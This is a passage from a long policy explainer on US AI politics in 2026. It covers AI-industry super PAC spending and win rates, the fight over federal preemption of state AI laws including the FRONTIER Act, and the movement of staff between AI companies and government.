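| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending in primaries | $27.4 million | about $23 million |
| Spending on general-election races to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner when NDTV Profit published its count.

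The groups' totals are far larger than their spending on particular races. Public First puts its total at $63 million, but the primaries and the general election up to 26 October account for only about $24 million of that. The rest could include last-minute spending and the nonprofit's issue advertising, which wouldn't appear in these counts. Leading the Future's gap is smaller, at about $19 million. It includes spending on at least one state race, the Florida governorship, where the network spent more than $2 million on the winner, Byron Donalds.

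Neither network was among the biggest spenders of the election. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk put in more than $445 million. The pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. reported $471 million in payments since January in its *FEC FORM 3X* (2026), filed a month after the vote.

### South Carolina

Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator Darline Graham took 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose platform included stronger protections for children online.

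News reports say that the network and its allies spent over $2 million, more than $4.1 million or $4.8 million on Graham. The first of these figures covers only American Mission, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The $4.8 million is the combined spending of American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future that joined the race in its final weeks. That leaves up to $2.8 million for Building the Future. (Miller and colleagues credit the whole $4.8 million to Building the Future, working "through two campaign arms", and American Mission is presumably one of the two.)

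NDTV Profit attributes the $4.1 million to the whole network. That is too large to be American Mission's share, so it is probably the network's combined spending at an earlier date. The best estimate of the total is therefore $4.8 million, and the other figures should not be added to it.

### Why the win rates say so little

A win rate of 85% sounds like strong evidence that the money worked. Suppose, though, that 40 of a network's 48 candidates are in seats that their party wins 98% of the time, and that the other eight are in races as uncertain as a coin toss. The number of winners we should expect if the money has no effect at all is

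40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2

About 43 of this imaginary network's 48 candidates, or 90%, would win without its spending changing any result. Leading the Future had 41 winners. The split between safe and uncertain seats is invented for the example, but Leading the Future's real spending also favored safe seats. Sledge found that only 31% of its general-election money up to 26 October had gone to competitive races, and most of that was for Graham. Gober, for example, ran in a Texas district where Trump had won 60.5% of the vote in 2024, according to Off the Kuff's *The AI candidates for Congress*.

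In 2024, Fairshake also backed the winner in 85% of the races where it spent at least $100,000 (52 of 61). Few people would call the two groups equally successful, since Fairshake's wins included three Senate and nine House battlegrounds.

Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it campaigned worse, either. It backed fewer candidates and spent far more on each, partly in contested primaries like Bores's. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, but that spending doesn't affect its win rate because the count covers only candidates it supported.

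An alternative is to weight the results by spending. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) uses FEC filings up to 13 November to calculate the share of each group's outside spending that helped the winner. The crypto committee Defend American Jobs spent $72.5 million on general-election races, and 22% of it helped winners. This measure keeps a cheap win in a safe seat from counting as much as an expensive loss, but it mostly reflects which party did well that year. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, scored 100%, and SLF PAC, which supports Republicans, scored 3%.

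The close races should be more informative, and most of Leading the Future's candidates in them lost. Besides backing Graham, American Mission spent over $500,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost to Democrats. In the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described Flint's district as reliably Republican. But the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz of Florida kept a hotly contested seat after Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on him in the primaries.

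We can learn little about the money's effect even from these four races, because the three Republicans lost and the one Democrat won in a year when Democrats did well nearly everywhere. At most, they show that Leading the Future's money couldn't overcome a strong national swing.

Money may have more effect in primaries, where many voters don't know the candidates and party loyalty can't settle the choice. Leading the Future says this is why it concentrated on primaries. For example, it spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean beat several left-wing rivals in Illinois. But it also backed two Senate candidates, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were already front-runners with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

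### Access and silence

Spending on safe seats makes more sense if the donors want to be on good terms with whoever sits in Congress than if they only want to change who sits there. A member with a safe seat is likely to stay for years and may come to chair a committee. NDTV Profit notes that such access is most useful for blocking or weakening a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, hinted at this after the election when he said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

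Early signs of whether this access influences politicians' positions are mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Think Big supported with nearly $600,000, said that he had concerns about AI but stressed American innovation and competitiveness. That is close to the network's own position, though he may well have held it already. McAdams, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. After Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on Donalds, he supported the kind of state AI regulation that its donors oppose.

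If its money made the difference, Public First achieved a more concrete result. Two candidates it backed, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote major state AI laws before winning seats in the House. It also spent over $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, win a close primary.

Deterring legislators from proposing AI regulation would be the most valuable result the industry could buy, and it is the hardest to detect. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that much of this spending sends a signal to other politicians. In his reading, Leading the Future warns them that it will go after anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First promises to support the same people. A legislator who takes the warning seriously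 may never introduce a bill, and no filing or vote will record that decision.

The politicians who did speak up in 2026 had little reason to regret it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. The threat of such spending also deters politicians only if they think it could happen again, and the loss of Brockman's $25 million makes another campaign like the one against Bores less likely.

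Still, the network had $34 million left in late October and says it will spend again in the 2028 campaign. By then, candidates may also risk attack for having the AI industry's support. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded and tech workers fund, spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who both lost. It has promised to oppose candidates whom the industry backs. The Democratic National Committee has also presented a rule for its 2028 presidential primary that requires candidates in the party's official debates to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs and political nonprofits run for them or against their rivals.

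## How far has the campaign to override state AI laws got?

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, although Republican leaders and the Trump administration have pushed for one since 2025 and large technology companies have lobbied for it. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt through the annual defense bill failed. The administration then tried to act without Congress, but by December 2026 its efforts had produced no court ruling against a state AI law. The leading House bill is now changing in the states' favour.

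### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a certain subject. In implied preemption, the statute contains no such clause, but a court concludes that federal law still overrides the state law. Courts usually reach that conclusion because the two laws conflict, either because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A court can also find that Congress regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for states to regulate it.

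In each case, only a federal law can displace the state law. An agency's rule can count if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. A president's instructions to his officials don't count, nor does an agency's opinion about what the law means. Congress has passed no AI safety statute, so a state AI law has little federal law to conflict with. Even people who want preemption accept that it has to come from Congress. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said in May 2026 that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

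The kind of preemption Congress chooses would determine whether states can set stricter audit rules than the federal government. Illinois already requires independent audits of frontier developers, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the main distinguishing feature of the state's bill. If a federal law required an outside assessment every six months and a state required one every three months, a federal ceiling would stop the state from enforcing its rule, so the developer would need two assessments a year. Under a federal floor, the stricter state rule would survive and the developer would need four.

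Congress could also displace only those state laws that conflict with its own. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed this in a March 2026 draft, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The state's three-month rule would probably survive under this approach too, because a developer could obey both laws by having four assessments a year.

A federal floor is harder to apply when a state rule is stricter in one way and weaker in another. A state might require one audit a year and publication of the full report, while federal law requires more audits but lets the developer redact trade secrets. Somebody would have to decide which rule protects the public better, and companies would have good reason to take that question to court.

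### Two attempts through bills that had to pass

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, included in the budget bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, where budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority rather than 60 votes. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without adding federal safety rules to replace them.

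State attorneys general objected to the moratorium, and more than 260 state legislators called it "reckless" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and many Republicans still wanted some form of preemption.

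Supporters of a ban on enforcing state AI laws tried again within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking for support to put the ban into the 2026 defense authorization bill. Trump backed him in a post that called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". But Quinlan found little public support from the party's leaders in the Senate, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the idea "a poison pill".

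Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that the attempt failed. Schatz's phrase suggests one reason attaching a measure to a must-pass bill can backfire. The leaders managing the bill need it to pass, so they have a reason to drop anything that might lose it votes.

Jonathan Walter, of a civil rights coalition that opposes preemption, told Quinlan that the second attempt reflected the tech industry's priorities and its lobbying money. He may be right about the priorities, but the lobbying had not produced a statute, even with Republicans in control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

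### Trying without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from non-deployment funds under BEAD, a $42 billion federal program to extend broadband. These funds are the money a state doesn't need for building networks.

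Neither measure cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution already overrides the law it challenges, and a state can keep its AI law if it is prepared to lose the broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president lacks the authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his dispute with the administration over the next year.

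On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat Colorado's AI Act and similar laws as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

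That claim nearly restates conflict preemption. The difficult part is showing that a federal scheme exists and that the state law conflicts with it. A policy statement can't settle either point, because in it the agency only explains to companies how it reads the law, and judges can read the law differently. EPIC replied in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

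These measures may have influenced states more through pressure than through legal force. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original. In February, the White House had told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill and considered it "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter couldn't preempt state law, but it may have helped to stop the bill from passing.

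### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress offers federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have placed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

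Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen and the labor federation AFL-CIO, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that some industry groups also opposed the draft.

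The sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats.

The bill places more duties on larger developers. The table follows the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced. The money thresholds cover the previous three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

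| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
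| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

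Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own plan. Every six months, the licensed organisation assesses whether the plan is good enough, which in the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. These powers are much stronger than anything in the voluntary commitments of 2023. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds by any other route.

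### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. This ceiling is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill doesn't define "new", so a state could argue that the ban doesn't apply to a law it had already passed.

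States would lose the power to write their own rules in the three areas. They could still apply general laws on fraud or civil rights to AI companies, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. State attorneys general could receive developers' incident reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

The clause in the July bill is narrower than the one in the June draft. Trahan's office had said the June draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the July bill, because the summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

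But the July clause is broader in one way, because it has no expiry date. Under the bill as introduced, the states would be shut out until Congress changed the law. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, criticised a three-year provision at a panel on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he was talking about the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year term belongs to the June draft.

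The limit on state laws would also start before the federal duties. Section 9 has no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, and the six-monthly assessments would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first organisation able to do them. In that gap, a state couldn't enforce its own rule and no federal rule would be in force to replace it. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

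The most serious problem would arise if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, so those models would fall outside the federal rules, and the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. States couldn't require audits or incident reports for these models either, because Section 9(b) protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Only Congress could close the gap, so under a ceiling like this, the time left to regulate would depend more heavily on Congress's ability to act a second time.

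### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November 2026, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a new summary of the bill. Federal rules would now set a minimum instead of a maximum ("floor preemption"), so stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

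Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

A federal floor would in principle solve the problem of cheaper training, because states could cover models that the federal law leaves out. It would also remove most of what the industry wanted from the bill, because developers would have to follow the federal rules plus any stricter rules that California or New York adopted. That falls short of the "single, clear national standard to build on" that Trahan praised the bill for in July, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's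 office.

### The case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made the industry's case on the same panel as Fiefia. He said that state laws can conflict. Some require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently. He argued that small businesses find it hardest to keep up with these differences, and that some may stop offering their services in certain states.

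These costs are real, but they have little bearing on frontier AI. Schruers's example comes from online safety law, and few small businesses can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fiefia's bill in Utah used the same threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers that earn at least $500 million a year. For companies of that size, the cost of a second safety report is small. They would have a stronger argument if two states imposed incompatible requirements on the same model, but Schruers offered no example of that.

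In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this, or about 94%, is extra tax revenue. That figure assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that preemption would speed it up, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and therefore tax receipts.

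The total depends heavily on Wagener's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It would fall to about $320 billion if the gain in tax revenue were half as large, and to about $39 billion if state laws didn't slow adoption at all. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what a ceiling on frontier safety rules alone would be worth.

### What the states want to keep

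The states' usual reply is that they act because Congress doesn't. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" that try out rules Congress can later copy, and the FRONTIER Act does borrow heavily from the state frontier laws. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court against state laws it was never meant to cover.

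Butler doesn't object to a national standard, but he wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law and leave real contradictions between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption. Companies would have less to fear from fifty sets of rules if few states saw a need to go further than Congress.

The two sides are closer on frontier AI than the fight over preemption suggests. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association recommended that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope and that states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia likewise told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Many state leaders therefore seem willing to let Congress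 take over catastrophic risk, the subject of the state frontier laws, though they have less reason to do so before Congress has rules of its own.

### Where things stood in December 2026

State frontier AI laws remained in force, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law. The bill will die when the current Congress ends in January. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats in the next Senate, one more than WilmerHale did. With 56 Democrats, an AI bill would need four Republican votes to get past a filibuster.

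Neither version of preemption would be easy to pass. A ceiling has to get through the House, where Democrats criticised even a three-year freeze, and a floor doesn't give Trump the single federal standard he asked for. Keith reports that at the December panel, Butler didn't expect a law within a year and Fiefia wasn't confident of one. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

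Delay is a problem for the companies too. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". A company that wants uniform national rules may therefore do better by accepting strong federal rules soon than by holding out for weak ones.

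## Who moves between AI companies and government?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped shape Trump's executive order against state AI laws while advising the White House on AI. His firm held stakes in hundreds of technology companies at the time. He is an example of the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates or buys from.

Some investors and executives take government jobs, and some officials leave to work for AI companies. Others advise the government part time while keeping their main jobs. The head of a large company can also influence policy without a government job, by calling the president. Ethics rules cover the jobs fairly closely but barely apply to these calls.

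### Taking office

The main federal conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal statute, Section 208 of Title 18. It bars executive branch officials from working on a matter that affects their own financial interests. Officials can comply by selling the affected investments or staying out of the matter. The government can also waive the ban if it decides that the investments aren't substantial enough to affect an official's work.

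Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Kupor of Andreessen Horowitz gave up fund and board positions to run the government's personnel office, a post that requires Senate confirmation.

Sriram Krishnan, who had much more to do with AI, was a general partner at the same firm until November 2024 and then became a senior White House adviser on AI. He worked on the administration's AI Action Plan and on the order against state laws, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). His old firm had lobbied for such an order for months. Krishnan left at the end of June 2026 to start an institution that will try to influence technology policy, and Sacks said he would stay on as an outside adviser.

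### Advising part time

As a special government employee, Sacks could work for the government for up to 130 days in any 12 months while keeping his job at his firm, Craft Ventures. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

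He could do this because the White House gave him two waivers. The first, from March 2025, let him work on rules for the whole crypto industry. The Lever quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The second followed in June and covered his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver, which makes that approval less reassuring. Outsiders couldn't check the claims in the waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form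 wasn't public, as a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website points out.

Administrations of both parties grant such waivers. In January 2021 the Biden administration let Andrew Slavitt work on the COVID-19 response even though his work could affect companies in which he had an interest, according to a list from the White House (2023). The same list shows that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, needed permission to meet with the New York Times because it had paid him $250 for an article. Critics found Sacks's waivers unusually broad.

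The 130-day limit on Sacks's service was another problem. Someone working every weekday from Trump's inauguration would have reached it in late July 2025. In September, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked Sacks how many days he had served. He stepped down in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time, and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

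Sacks remained influential after leaving. That spring, Trump was about to sign an order asking developers to give the government early access to their new models. Sacks persuaded him to delay it by arguing that a voluntary system could become mandatory, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. The version Trump signed weeks later gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in the earlier plan. Former officials don't face the ethics limits they had in office, according to the same story.

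Like Sacks, other people from the technology industry have worked for governments part-time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. In Britain the technology investor Matt Clifford advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI for the first half of 2025.

### From government to the companies

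US law lets officials join an AI company the day after they leave government, but it limits whom they may contact. They may never lobby the government on a specific case, such as a contract, that they were personally involved in as officials. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. Neither rule stops them from advising colleagues who lobby.

| Person | Government post | Company post | Year announced |
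|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency until 2024 | Board member, OpenAI | 2024 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology adviser on Biden's National Security Council | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until 2024 | Part-time adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft | 2025 |
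| George Osborne | British finance minister until 2016 | Head of work with national governments, OpenAI | 2025 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term | President and vice chairman, Meta | 2026 |

OpenAI also hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic has hired from both parties. Its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, had worked in Biden's Justice Department and for Senate Democrats, and her colleague Mary Croghan had been a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee, the Washington Examiner reports.

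British ministers have to seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving office, and normally can't lobby the government during that time. The advisory committee told Sunak not to lobby for Anthropic or Microsoft. Osborne had left office nine years before he joined OpenAI, so these rules no longer applied to him.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of moves between frontier AI companies and government. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, publishes profiles of people it calls "AI villains". These profiles are useful for dates and careers, but they can't show how common such moves are, because the group picks people it objects to. The table above can't show this either, because it covers only prominent people.

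### What a contact is worth

A former official can offer a company both knowledge and contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by tracking how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, for example, so a sudden drop in revenue must come largely from the lost contact.

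Revenue fell by 24% on average as soon as the senator left, and it stayed down. For the typical lobbyist, that was a drop of about $182,000 a year in what clients paid for the lobbying, not in the lobbyist's salary.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, found that lobbyists tended to follow politicians they knew to new subjects. If a friendly member of Congress moved to a defense committee, for example, a health lobbyist would tend to start lobbying on defense, whereas a lobbyist who mainly sold expertise would stick to health. Some lobbyists were real experts, and even politicians of the other party listened to them. But lobbyists earned extra money for contacts more consistently than for expertise.

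Both studies measure what clients will pay, and clients could be wrong about what they get. They also study lobbying of Congress, but many of the decisions that matter most to AI companies now come from the White House and the Commerce Department. Still, AI companies behave as if the findings apply to them. Anthropic recently hired Avenue Solutions, a firm that advertises its "well-established relationships with Democratic Members", and Nvidia sought Democratic lobbyists after the party won Congress in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

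### Nvidia's export licenses

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, built a close relationship with Trump without taking a government job, and met him several times in 2025. The law doesn't count a chief executive as a lobbyist if he spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying.

Huang wanted to sell AI chips to China, but US export controls restricted such sales for national security reasons. He argued that the controls had spurred China to make its own chips. In December 2025, after he had lobbied for months, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. The government would take 25% of the revenue, up from 15% in an August deal, and the newer Blackwell chips stayed banned, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*.

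By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that 150,000 of these were for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. That is twice the per-customer limit that sources had described in ARY News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

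None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Trump added Huang to his delegation to Beijing that month, but China still wouldn't let its companies buy them. Trump said this was because "they want to develop their own", Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in its third quarter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but around 600,000 chips were stuck in Hong Kong and the company stopped shipping in November.

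We can't tell how much Huang influenced the American decision, because the administration's own technology advisers already favoured exports. *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sacks urged senators in September 2025 to drop the GAIN AI Act's limits on chip exports. Krishnan argued publicly that exports would protect American companies' market share. The Treasury also stood to gain a quarter of the sales revenue.

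### Trump and Nvidia's board

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. China has denied the allegation. Megaspeed already faced claims that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Huang admitted an affair with the former executive and resigned on 12 November. Five days later Nvidia's chairman said the board didn't intend to bring him back.

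Over the weekend of 21 November, Vice President JD Vance worked to secure assurances for Nvidia's board that the administration didn't consider Jensen Huang a threat to national security and that he faced no criminal charges (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026)). Trump publicly called for Huang's return on Sunday. The board unanimously reinstated him as CEO on Monday, and Nvidia's shares rose 31%. According to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

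Trump owns Nvidia shares through investment accounts that he says independent advisers control. Section 208 normally stops officials from intervening in companies whose shares they own, but it exempts the president and vice president. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he hadn't known about Trump's stake and didn't believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

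Much of the pressure came from the government, so this is not proof of Nvidia's power over it. The president pushed a private company that depends on his administration for export licenses to change its mind about who should run it, and Huang now owes him a great deal.

Huang's friendship with Trump didn't protect Nvidia from the rest of the government, either. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. On the day Huang returned, it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and the leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in the annual defense bill. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he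 fails to appear on 17 December. Access that depends on one friendly president also becomes a target for his opponents, who are about to control Congress.

### Anthropic's dispute with the administration

Anthropic was on worse terms with the White House. In late 2025 Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Early the next year the Pentagon blacklisted the company because it wouldn't let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Before that, Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and was for a time the only AI company approved for classified military use.

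Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration appeared to improve after Amodei met officials at the White House. But on 6 June 2026 Trump told the national security agencies to work with more than one AI provider (The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*). The same month, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's models offline.

Anthropic had lobbyists with good Republican contacts throughout this period, and had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republicans. OpenAI had more reason to expect goodwill, since its president and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC, but Axios reported in July that it too faced government delays in releasing a model. So neither contacts nor donations reliably protect an AI company from trouble with the government.

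The comparison with Nvidia doesn't isolate the effect of access, because Nvidia was asking for permission to sell something and Anthropic was refusing to sell on the government's terms. The administration might have punished a better-connected company for the same refusal.

These cases all depended heavily on officials' discretion. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in single companies, with few published standards. Without published rules to follow, a company needs to know what a few officials want, so personal access becomes more valuable the longer Congress goes without legislating. But an administration that can take a leading developer's models offline clearly still has the power to restrain these companies, whether or not Congress can pass a law.

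### The case for hiring insiders

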